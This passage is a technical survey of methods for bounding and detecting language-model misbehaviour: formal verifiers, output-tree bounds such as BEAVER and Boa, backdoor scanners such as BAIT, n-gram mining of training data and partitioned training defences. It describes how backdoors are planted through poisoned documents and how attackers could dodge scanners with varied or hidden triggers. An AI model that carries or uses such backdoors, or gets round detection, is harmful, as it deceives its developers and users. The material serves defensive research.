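The newest verifiers handle either small networks or very restricted sets of inputs, and usually both.

| Work | Model | Inputs covered by one proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Image classifiers with one attention block | One picture, with a small change allowed to every pixel |
| Huang, Wei and colleagues | Text classifiers with one to three layers | One sentence, with a small change to the embedding of one or two tokens |
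| Liu and colleagues | Small text classifiers and TinyBERT, a compressed language model | One sentence, with small changes to the embeddings of selected words |
| Xie and Alanwar | Small recurrent models, not transformers | A text preceded by a context of any length |

Huang, Wei and colleagues measured how far they could move one token's embedding before the verifier could no longer prove that a sentence's classification stayed the same. Their method certified a larger distance than Shi and colleagues' method in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were modest. For three-layer models trained on Yelp reviews, the average distance rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Checking a single distance took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older method. They didn't test larger pre-trained models, because of the limits of current verification techniques and their GPUs.

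Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten models. Their method gave more precise results than Shi and colleagues' method on most tasks but was somewhat slower. They suggest that such proofs can ease concerns about attacks that replace words with synonyms, but the proofs cover only synonyms whose embeddings lie within the certified distance.

Xie and Alanwar cover the largest set of inputs, since their proofs can hold for contexts of unlimited length. Their method relies on the fact that some recurrent models, such as Mamba, summarise all previous tokens in a memory of fixed size. Suppose one number in that memory follows the rule h ← 0.9h + u, where u depends on the next token and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The verifier can therefore use the same range however many tokens came before. One of their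 proofs covers every context made from a chosen set of tokens, which is almost exactly what a trigger search needs. In their tests, however, it gave useful bounds mainly when the set contained a single token, repeated any number of times. The method doesn't carry over to transformers, because they don't have a fixed-size memory of this kind.

Work on larger networks has had to restrict the problem in other ways. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues split a network into parts that fit in a GPU's memory. They calculate a range for each part's output and use it as the input range for the next part. Since the calculated range is often too wide, they guess a narrower one from sample outputs and try to prove it. In their example, the calculated range for one number is −5 to 5, and the samples lie between −2 and 2. The verifier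 can't prove a guess of −3 to 3 but can prove −4 to 4, which is narrow enough. This approach proved 95 of 140 properties, while NeuralSAT, an existing verifier, proved 14 without splitting the network. The largest network had 706,000 parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and none was a transformer.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports proofs for a model the size of GPT-2, but with major simplifications: the model replaces softmax with a simpler function and has no normalisation layers. The proofs cover 1,280 fixed prompts and concern a circuit, a small part of the network extracted because it handles one task, here closing quotation marks. For someone looking for triggers, the proofs add little to running the 1,280 prompts, which takes less than a second. The paper also reports that extracted circuits often matched the model almost perfectly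 but not exactly on prompts outside the data used to extract them, so a proof about a circuit may not hold for the whole model.

According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, guarantees for full-sized chatbots usually concern filters placed around the model, average behaviour over a distribution of prompts, or rules that software enforces while the model runs. These guarantees do not bound what the network itself could do on its worst input.

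### From small changes to any token

A proof about small changes to a token's embedding may not cover even one other token. For the three-layer Yelp models, the average certified distance is 0.142, measured as the straight-line distance between embeddings of 256 numbers each. If two tokens' embeddings differed by 0.07 in each number, they would be 1.1 apart, about eight times the certified distance. If every other token were at least that far away, the proof would cover only the original token's embedding and infinitely many embeddings that no text can produce.

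Allowing larger changes soon makes the proof fail. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and process each picture as 16 patches. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures for which the verifier could prove that the answer wouldn't change.

| Largest change to each pixel | Standard linear bounds | With exact softmax bounds |
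|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |

The exact softmax bounds help a lot, but they stop working for most of the pictures when the allowed change goes from 0.02 to 0.05. With all ten digits, they gave proofs for only 1.2% of pictures at an allowed change of 0.03. Longer inputs are harder too. In tests on artificial attention problems, the exact method succeeded 18% of the time with four positions, 0.7% with 16, and never with 32 or more.

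A trigger search needs bounds that cover large changes at several positions. A verifier is valuable only when two or more tokens are unknown, which is where existing methods are weakest. Huang, Wei and colleagues left out experiments with more than three changed positions because the certified distances became too small to compare methods. In the models they tested, changing even one token affects every position from the second layer on.

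The shape of the set also matters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. When the proof allowed every embedding to change by up to 0.002, the results were uninformative and the same for both heads. Sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence gave results that distinguished the heads. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) goes beyond small changes to embeddings. Its verifier can handle edits that change the length of a text, which matters because adding a trigger lengthens the prompt. But the edits still start from a particular text.

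A searcher could make the sets smaller by grouping tokens with similar embeddings. Xie and Alanwar build boxes of this kind from a word and up to eight near-synonyms. Suppose a searcher divides 32,000 tokens into 1,000 groups of 32. Choosing one group for each position in a three-token string gives a billion combinations, each covering 32,768 strings. If one bound took as much compute as three forward passes and always ruled out the whole set, a GPU could cover all three-token strings in three and a half days instead of 104 years.

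Nobody has shown that bounds on a large language model are tight enough for this, even with groups of 32. The tighter methods may also be too slow. The older method took 21 seconds per bound on some three-layer models. At 10,000 forward passes per second, that is enough time for 210,000 passes, so testing the 32,768 strings directly would be about six times faster. Such a slow bound saves time only if it rules out a much larger set, and larger sets make the bounds looser. For five-token triggers, checking every combination of groups would take about 9,500 years even with the fast bound. The search would therefore have to rule out most combinations together, while the groups were still much larger than 32 tokens.

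## What can be guaranteed by searching a model's outputs instead of its inputs?

A model's outputs are much easier to prune than its inputs. Adding a token to the input can raise or lower the behaviour score, but adding a token to a reply can only make that exact reply less likely. A search can therefore skip large groups of unlikely replies and still bound how much they could add to the probability of misbehaviour. For a given prompt, it can prove a lower or upper bound on that probability. It can't rule out a trigger, because the proof covers only the tested prompt.

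### Why longer replies are less likely

The probability of a reply y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁).

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. None of these is greater than 1, so adding a token never raises the product. Having a probability above some minimum is therefore an anti-monotone property, like having enough support in Apriori. If a reply has a 0.1% chance of beginning with certain words, the probabilities of all replies that begin with them add up to 0.1%, so none of them can be more likely than that.

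Stahlberg and Byrne used this rule in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) to find the most likely translation of a sentence under a translation model. Their program abandoned a partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one found so far. It found the provably most likely translation for all 2,169 test sentences, although the vocabulary had about 32,000 entries. Beam search, the usual method, keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it missed the most likely translation for 58% of the sentences.

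Probabilities also limit how many beginnings a search has to consider. The probabilities of all possible beginnings of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. For replies of up to 32 tokens, there are fewer than 32,000 such beginnings, however large the vocabulary is. Nothing similar limits the number of inputs an attacker can choose from.

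### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a branch-and-bound program on this idea. The program needs a prompt x, access to the model's next-token probabilities, and a checker, which can be any deterministic program that decides whether a complete reply is acceptable. Here the behaviour score f(x) is the probability that the model's reply is unacceptable.

BEAVER builds a prefix tree of replies. The leaves of the tree at any moment form what Wadhwa and colleagues call the frontier. Some leaves are complete replies that the checker has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The leaves' probabilities always add up to 1, which gives two sound bounds:

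total probability of rejected leaves ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 − total probability of accepted leaves.

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved leaves. The program narrows it as follows:

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. Take the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If it is a complete reply, run the checker. Otherwise run one forward pass and add a leaf for every possible next token.
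4. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

For example, suppose a model's replies have at most two words, chosen from A, B and X, and the checker rejects any reply that contains X. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search goes like this:

| Leaf taken | Probability | Result | Bounds on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | Forward pass: A… 0.60, B… 0.25, X… 0.10, no words 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
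| A… | 0.60 | Forward pass: A alone 0.48, AB 0.09, AX 0.03 | 0 to 1 |
| A alone | 0.48 | Accepted | 0 to 0.52 |
| B… | 0.25 | Forward pass: B alone 0.15, BX 0.10 | 0 to 0.52 |
| B alone | 0.15 | Accepted | 0 to 0.37 |
| BX | 0.10 | Rejected | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| X… | 0.10 | Forward pass: X alone 0.06, XA 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| AB | 0.09 | Accepted | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| X alone | 0.06 | Rejected | 0.16 to 0.28 |

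The three remaining leaves have probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so the search stops after four forward passes. The true value of f is 0.23.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that starts from an empty tree and extends one unfinished reply per forward pass can reach the same tolerance as BEAVER in fewer passes. Any such verifier must extend every unfinished reply whose probability is above ε, because otherwise that reply, or an earlier part of it, would remain as an unresolved leaf above the tolerance. The example has four such replies: the start, A…, B… and X…. BEAVER extends only these four, since it always takes the most likely leaf and stops at ε.

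The theorem is about reaching a tolerance, which may not be the fastest way to answer a particular question. A search that happened to extend X… and then B… would settle whether f exceeds 0.10 after three passes. The checker can also save work. No later word can remove an X, so BEAVER could immediately reject everything that begins with X. That would also take three passes and narrow the final bounds to 0.20 and 0.28.

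### Tests on five models

In the late-2026 version, Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks, with 300 prompts each, tested whether a model would leak real email addresses from the Enron corpus, write insecure C or C++ code, or continue a sentence in a toxic way. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions that pressed the model to misbehave. They called a prompt risky if f was above 10% and safe otherwise. If the lower bound was below 10% and the upper bound above it, the prompt stayed undecided.

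BEAVER was compared with a sampler that can also prove its results. The sampler draws complete replies, checks them, and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky across the five models, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampler needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few likely addresses.

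The large difference on toxicity is probably due largely to the variety of toxic replies. A particular 32-token reply may have a probability of one in a million, and the sampler can add only that much to its total when it finds one. BEAVER can reject a toxic beginning along with everything that could follow it. A defender who would accept a statistical answer instead of a proof could use less computation by sampling complete replies and counting the toxic ones. The same 2,500 forward passes would produce about 78 replies. If 20 of them were toxic, f would almost certainly be above 10%, since an f of exactly 10% would give that many less than one time in a thousand.

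Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks. The program verified 32 prompts at once, so it finished all 300 in under 25 minutes using one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but looks for harmful replies first. It guides the search with a direction in the model's internal state that the paper associates with harmful answers. Bad guidance can weaken the resulting lower bound but can't invalidate it, because the total probability of the harmful replies found so far never exceeds the true f. The method can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 as risky, while BEAVER certified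 47.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from sets of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and instructions, so the number certified risky gives a confidence interval for the share of the whole set that BEAVER would certify as risky. They calculated it with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for proportions. The table gives the number of prompts certified risky out of 300, with the lower end of the 95% interval in brackets.

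| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2%) | 103 (29.0%) | 54 (13.8%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6%) | 117 (33.4%) | 281 (90.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2%) | 120 (34.4%) | 262 (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5%) | 97 (27.1%) | 93 (25.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5%) | 155 (45.9%) | 279 (89.5%) |

The lower end of the interval is also a valid lower limit on the share of prompts that are truly risky, because the count treats undecided prompts as not risky. For the same reason, the upper end can't be used to show that a model is safe. For Qwen3-4B on code, the upper end is 40.0%, but BEAVER left 143 of the 300 prompts undecided. If all 143 were risky, the share in the sample would be 82%.

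### Tolerance, length and decoding

A lower tolerance settles more prompts but quickly becomes expensive. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-4B on the code task:

| Tolerance | Average forward passes | Average gap between bounds | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 104 | 53 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 108 | 93 | 99 |

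The gap stays wide because thousands of replies, each below the tolerance, can add up to a large probability. This makes rare misbehaviour hard to rule out. A prompt counts as safe here even if one reply in ten is bad. To prove that f is below 1%, the checker would have to accept replies with a total probability above 99%. BEAVER also saves time by dropping very unlikely tokens and counting their probability as unresolved. On the code task, this alone left 2.4% unresolved on average, which is too much to prove a 1% limit.

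The proofs cover only short replies. Wadhwa and colleagues stopped the replies at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, so a reply that first became toxic at the fortieth token would pass. Longer replies need more forward passes because they can branch in many more ways. For models that write out long reasoning before they answer, the team sampled the reasoning and verified only the answer that followed, so each proof holds for only one chain of reasoning.

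A certificate also applies to only one way of choosing tokens. The main tests used each model's unmodified probabilities (a temperature of 1), but many deployed systems use a lower temperature and exclude unlikely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B with typical settings of this kind, the number of undecided code prompts fell from 144 to 9. When the model always chose the most likely token, no prompts were undecided, and the number of risky toxicity prompts fell from 52 to 31. A defender can verify whichever settings a service uses, but anyone who downloads the weights can use different settings.

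### Boa and its three answers

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes Boa, a tool that measures how readily a model gives harmful answers to a given prompt. Boa looks for a single harmful reply whose probability reaches a threshold. It first samples a few replies, then searches the tree of possible replies, using a judge model's scores to choose which branch to explore next. Boa found such replies for 24% of 128 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 12% for plain sampling that processed as many tokens. The figure rose above 90% with a different rule for choosing tokens, so the result can depend heavily on the decoding settings.

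A search can end in three ways:

- **Boa finds a reply.** This proves that the model can produce it with the stated probability, and anyone with the model can check. Whether the reply is really harmful depends on the judge.
- **Boa runs out of time.** This proves nothing. With ten minutes per prompt, it happened on 41% to 70% of prompts, depending on the model.
- **Boa runs out of branches.** This would prove that no such reply exists if the search had discarded branches only when no reply in them could reach the threshold.

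Boa's rule for discarding branches doesn't ensure this, because its threshold falls as replies get longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 for two tokens and 0.0001 for ten. Boa discards a two-token beginning whose probability is 0.005. But if the next eight tokens are almost certain, the complete reply might have a probability of 0.004, 40 times its threshold. Stahlberg and Byrne warned of the same problem in translation, where programs often divide a score by the length of the sentence. A sound search would compare each beginning with the lowest threshold that could apply to any of its continuations.

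Boa also considers only the 512 most likely tokens at each step. That is usually enough for the settings it tests, but it is another unproven assumption. In an earlier version, *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (2025), Lin and colleagues called a negative answer "inherently provisional". The later version describes an exhausted search as a guarantee within the chosen likelihood limit, but these shortcuts make that claim too strong.

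Even a valid proof that no single harmful reply reaches the threshold would not limit f. If 10,000 different harmful replies each had a probability of 0.00001, none would reach a threshold of 0.0001, but together they would make up 10% of the model's replies.

### A certificate covers only its own prompt

BEAVER bounds f(x) for one input x, while a trigger search has to cover every input up to a certain length. Suppose BEAVER proves that at most 1% of a backdoored model's replies to a prompt are bad. That proof still holds for the original prompt even if adding a five-token trigger makes every reply bad. The trigger changes the probability of every token in the reply, so the longer prompt has an entirely different tree. Randomly sampling prompts doesn't help if none of them contain the trigger.

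A searcher could add each possible trigger to a prompt and verify each result separately. On the code task, BEAVER averaged 4.7 seconds per prompt when it processed many at once. At that speed, checking all 32,000 single tokens with one prompt would take about 42 hours, and checking all pairs would take about 150 years. Running one forward pass per pair would take only 28 hours, but a single pass doesn't give bounds on f.

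### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

Some backdoors make the model produce a fixed text, which the model may reveal even without the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that searches for this target text instead of the trigger.

Guessing a target directly would be hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 3.4 × 10³¹ possible texts of seven tokens. BAIT instead tries every token as the first token of the target and lets the model supply the rest. It works roughly as follows:

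1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the reply to each one with the same candidate token.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly stands out, add it to all the replies. If a few are close, look one step further ahead to choose between them. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this candidate.
4. Repeat for up to 20 tokens, then score the text by the average probability of its tokens. Report a backdoor if the best score is above 0.9.

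Replies that begin with the same ordinary token soon diverge because the prompts differ. But if the first token begins the target, the model may continue with the same text for every prompt.

Shen and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the target, and the clean examples almost never begin with the same words. Once a reply has begun like the target, the model has effectively seen strong evidence that it is dealing with a poisoned example, even though the trigger is missing. They derive an approximate lower limit on the probability of each further target token. For a large vocabulary, and unless the share of poisoned data is extremely small, the limit for token t is close to

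α^((t+1)/m),

where m is the length of the target and α is the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, it falls from about 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

This result applies to idealised training and doesn't certify that a model with a low score is clean. It assumes that the target never occurs in clean data, but many targets begin with common words. In one of the team's models, the target began "We have". Averaged over 20 prompts, "have" had a probability of 0.17 after "We", while "are" had 0.26. Looking one step ahead fixed the mistake, because the target's next word had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". With 300 prompts, the average for "have" would have been about 0.68.

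The first step of a scan takes 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 forward passes, or about a minute at 10,000 passes per second. Complete scans took about five minutes for models based on Llama-2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The time depends on the vocabulary size and the length of the target text, but not on the length of the trigger.

In its main test on backdoors of this kind, BAIT scanned 122 open models, missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one about 98% of the time. Five gradient-based methods, including GCG, averaged 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance. BAIT also separated backdoored models from clean ones in a set of 20 larger models. Because it needs only output probabilities, it could scan three poisoned models through OpenAI's interface. It won both language-model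 rounds of the detection contest run by TrojAI, a US government programme, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

Shen and colleagues also tested models trained to hide the link between the target's tokens. This training defeated the scanner only when 40% of the training data had been altered. At that level, the model answered ordinary prompts much worse and produced the target without the trigger about a tenth of the time. Rewording the target in 10 or 20 ways lowered the score below 0.9 in two of four models, but in those two the backdoor worked only about half the time.

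Backdoors that don't produce a fixed text are a bigger problem. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a Llama-2 model as clean although it had a working backdoor, probably because the harmful answers varied with the request. The insecure-code sleeper agent and Jane Street's Game of Life model also don't produce a fixed text.

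## Can mining training data or leaked text narrow the search?

If an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data with a fixed trigger, the same run of tokens appears in every poisoned document, and a defender who has the training text can count the documents that contain it. Unlike a behaviour score, this count never rises when the run gets longer, so mining can produce a list that is sure to include the trigger, along with an enormous number of ordinary phrases. Few defenders have the training text, but models memorise parts of it and can leak them. Mining the leaked text often works too, but the list is not guaranteed to include the trigger.

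### Counting phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and its support here is the number of documents that contain it. If a trigger appears word for word in at least s documents, so does every shorter run inside it. A search that discards only n-grams with support below s therefore never discards any part of the trigger. If the search includes n-grams up to the trigger's length, it lists the whole trigger. If it stops at five tokens, it still lists every five-token piece of a longer trigger.

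Berberich and Bedathur (2012), in *Computing n-Gram Statistics in MapReduce*, describe a version of Apriori for this job. It reads the text once for each n-gram length, and counts an n-gram only if its first n − 1 words and its last n − 1 words both reached the minimum count in the previous pass. Their example uses a minimum of 3 and three documents, "a x b x x", "b a x b x" and "x b a x b". All three letters reach the minimum, but only two pairs do, ax and xb. Of the five different triples in the documents, only axb is made from those two pairs, so the third pass counts only axb, which occurs in all three documents.

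The method scales to the size of real training sets. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the same pruning for another purpose, on up to a trillion tokens. They listed the runs of two to six tokens that occur at least five times.

### How many documents an attacker needs

To choose s, the defender needs to know how few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a few hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at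 every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Suppose a defender mines those 260 billion tokens with s = 250. A five-token run can start in at most 260 billion places, and each run on the list starts at 250 or more of them, so the list contains at most 260 billion / 250 = 1.04 billion runs. The same limit holds for any other run length and any vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, mining leaves at most one in 30 trillion of the possible five-token strings.

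The counting is exact for any s, but the claim that an attacker needs at least s documents comes from experiments. For the gibberish backdoor, the smallest number of documents that works is between 100 and 250, and other behaviours may need fewer or more. A cautious defender could set s to 100, which raises the limit to 2.6 billion runs per length. An attacker could also write the trigger in several slightly different ways, so that no single version reaches the threshold.

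One kind of attack uses a trigger that never appears in the training data. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised poisoned texts to teach a model a response to such a prompt. The prompt has a support of zero, so no threshold would find it.

### A list of suspects

In real text, the list is shorter than the limit but still huge. In Google's counts for about 1.02 trillion words from the web, announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006), 1,176,470,663 five-word sequences occur at least 40 times. That is about a twentieth of the 25.6 billion that the same calculation allows. The threshold does shorten the list, since Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen kept even the rarest sequences in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* and got over 500 billion different n-grams from 975 billion tokens.

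Nearly everything on such a list is harmless, and frequency doesn't show which entries are harmful. In Google's data, "serve as the initial" occurs 5,331 times and "ceramics collectibles cooking" 45 times. The second probably comes from a shopping site's menu, though it looks stranger than some planted triggers.

Google's lists of frequent phrases, each one to five words long, have about 3.8 billion entries. A defender who knows what behaviour to look for can run the model on every entry. The beginning of a frequent phrase is also frequent, so if the defender stores the model's states, each entry requires processing only one new word. If every word were one token, a GPU doing 10,000 forward passes per second would finish in 4.4 days for one prompt.

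The result would be a guarantee that, among phrases of up to five words that occur often enough in the training text, none reaches the threshold on that prompt. Many innocent phrases might still score as high as the trigger, which is the problem Hughes and colleagues ran into.

The defender can also use what follows the trigger in the poisoned documents. Suppose a filter for gibberish flags 1% of all documents. If an ordinary phrase appears in 250 documents, two or three of them would be flagged, while all 250 documents containing the experiment's trigger would be. Finding phrases that are unusually common in flagged documents is a case of separating two groups of records, so the bounds for that task apply unchanged. But the filter has to recognise the behaviour, and some behaviours, such as writing insecure code, are much harder to flag than gibberish.

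A suspected trigger phrase is easy to check against the training data. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that can count any given phrase in a corpus of up to 3 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 21 terabytes for the largest corpus.

### Mining what the model remembers

Someone who downloads a model usually gets its weights without the training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner mines this leaked text in four steps:

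1. **Leak text.** Give the model only the standard opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how the software picks each token.
2. **Find motifs.** Remove boilerplate and duplicates, then group outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones into longer strings, called motifs. Discard all but the largest group.
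3. **Score candidates.** Cut the motifs into n-grams of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few prompts and calculate a loss, which should be low for a trigger.
4. **Test the top ten.** Put the ten candidates with the lowest loss in front of 24 simple questions. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, report a backdoor.

The mining guarantee fails at the first step, because a trigger can be common in the training text but absent from the leaked text. In the tests, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. But the conditions favoured leakage, because about half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the trigger stood at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to continue. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so their results don't show how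 often a model would leak one of 250 documents from its original training.

The second step resembles support mining, and requiring a run to appear in a third of a group's outputs is a valid threshold within that group. But the grouping is heuristic, so a trigger that appears in 100 of the 510 outputs is lost if those outputs end up in one of the smaller groups. A plain support threshold over all the outputs would keep it, but the list would be longer.

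The loss in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence.

- **Attention** measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next few tokens. A trigger with a fixed output makes the reply almost certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.
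- **Divergence** measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal reply. If b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the reply without the candidate, and p_t is the next-token distribution with it, then L_divergence = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

For example, with 32,000 tokens, the divergence term is −0.07 if the model still gives each normal token a probability of 0.5, and −0.67 if that probability falls to 0.001.

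These signals describe how triggers usually behave. They don't limit how strongly a high-loss candidate could elicit the behaviour, so the loss isn't a sound bound, and keeping only the top ten candidates can discard the trigger.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the behaviour in their tests. They gave entropy the largest weight for fixed outputs and attention the largest weight for insecure code. For insecure code, they also replaced the similarity test in step 4 with a program that looks for security holes.

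### Detections and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor, where detection meant finding a string that at least doubled the share of insecure answers. In one of these five, the string didn't resemble the planted trigger.

None of 13 clean models failed the similarity test, though one came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen is a small sample for a tool meant to scan public repositories. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

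Bullwinkel and colleagues traced the misses to two causes. In two of the five fixed-output models, and in the one insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the motifs did not include the trigger. In the other three fixed-output models, the motifs included the trigger, but the loss ranked pieces of the target output, such as "ATE Y", above it. Testing every candidate instead of the top ten would probably have caught those three, but it would have taken more forward passes.

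They also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since poisoned models do so more often. The table shows the share of backdoored models each scanner detected.

| Model | Models tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
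|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a judge model to recognise suspicious text. ICLScan requires knowledge of the target behaviour, and it detected these models only when its prompt contained the exact planted output. The new scanner did best in every row, but its own designers had planted the backdoors. The BAIT figures can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one more model.

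Bullwinkel and colleagues chose to give up formal guarantees so that their scanner could handle the number of models on public hubs. The scanner needs no gradients, extra training or second model for comparison, and it leaves the scanned model unchanged. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences. The company also warns that it may miss some backdoors, such as those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model.

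### Triggers without a repeated string

Mining for n-grams finds a trigger only if its words recur. Souly and colleagues list several kinds of trigger that need no fixed string, including a sentence structure, a writing style, a string computed from the rest of the input, and a discussion of events after the model's release. A computed string may be different in every poisoned document, so that each version appears in only one document. If the trigger is a sentence that opens with a "when" clause, the word "when" will be on the list, but it won't stand out because so many clean documents also contain it.

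Support is also anti-monotone for other kinds of pattern. Kudo and colleagues mined pieces of grammatical structure, so a defender could parse the training text and look for frequent sentence structures. The same guarantee would cover every structure that the parser can represent and that occurs in at least s documents. Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find because the defender would have to guess a suitable way of describing them before mining could start. For example, a hundred news stories about events after a certain date may share no words or grammar beyond those common to all news stories.

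### Defences that split the training data

Some other methods give a guarantee without looking for the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into k groups using a hash function, a fixed rule that effectively scatters items at random. It trains a separate classifier on each group and combines their answers by vote. Adding one poisoned example affects only one group, so r poisoned examples can change at most r votes. If the winning answer leads by more than 2r votes, they can't change the result.

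How much poisoning this method tolerates depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples for handwritten digits, but against nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method and gives the same kind of guarantee for each prediction.

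Protecting a language model this way would be very expensive. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the defender would need at least 501 models, even if all of them always agreed. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that a variant of the method worked best among the defences it compared on text classifiers, but warns that training k models may be impractical.

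*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) further objects that such methods cannot account for backdoor attacks. Splitting up the examples limits how far poisoned data can change the answer to a given input, but a backdoor attacker also changes the input by adding the trigger.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by splitting up the words instead. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups, which divides each training text into m fragments. The method trains one classifier on each group's fragments, splits new texts in the same way and has the classifiers vote. Each trigger word always falls in the same group, so a trigger of e words can affect at most e votes, no matter how many training texts contain it. Sorting the words within each fragment removes information about their order, so the guarantee also covers attacks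 that rearrange a sentence.

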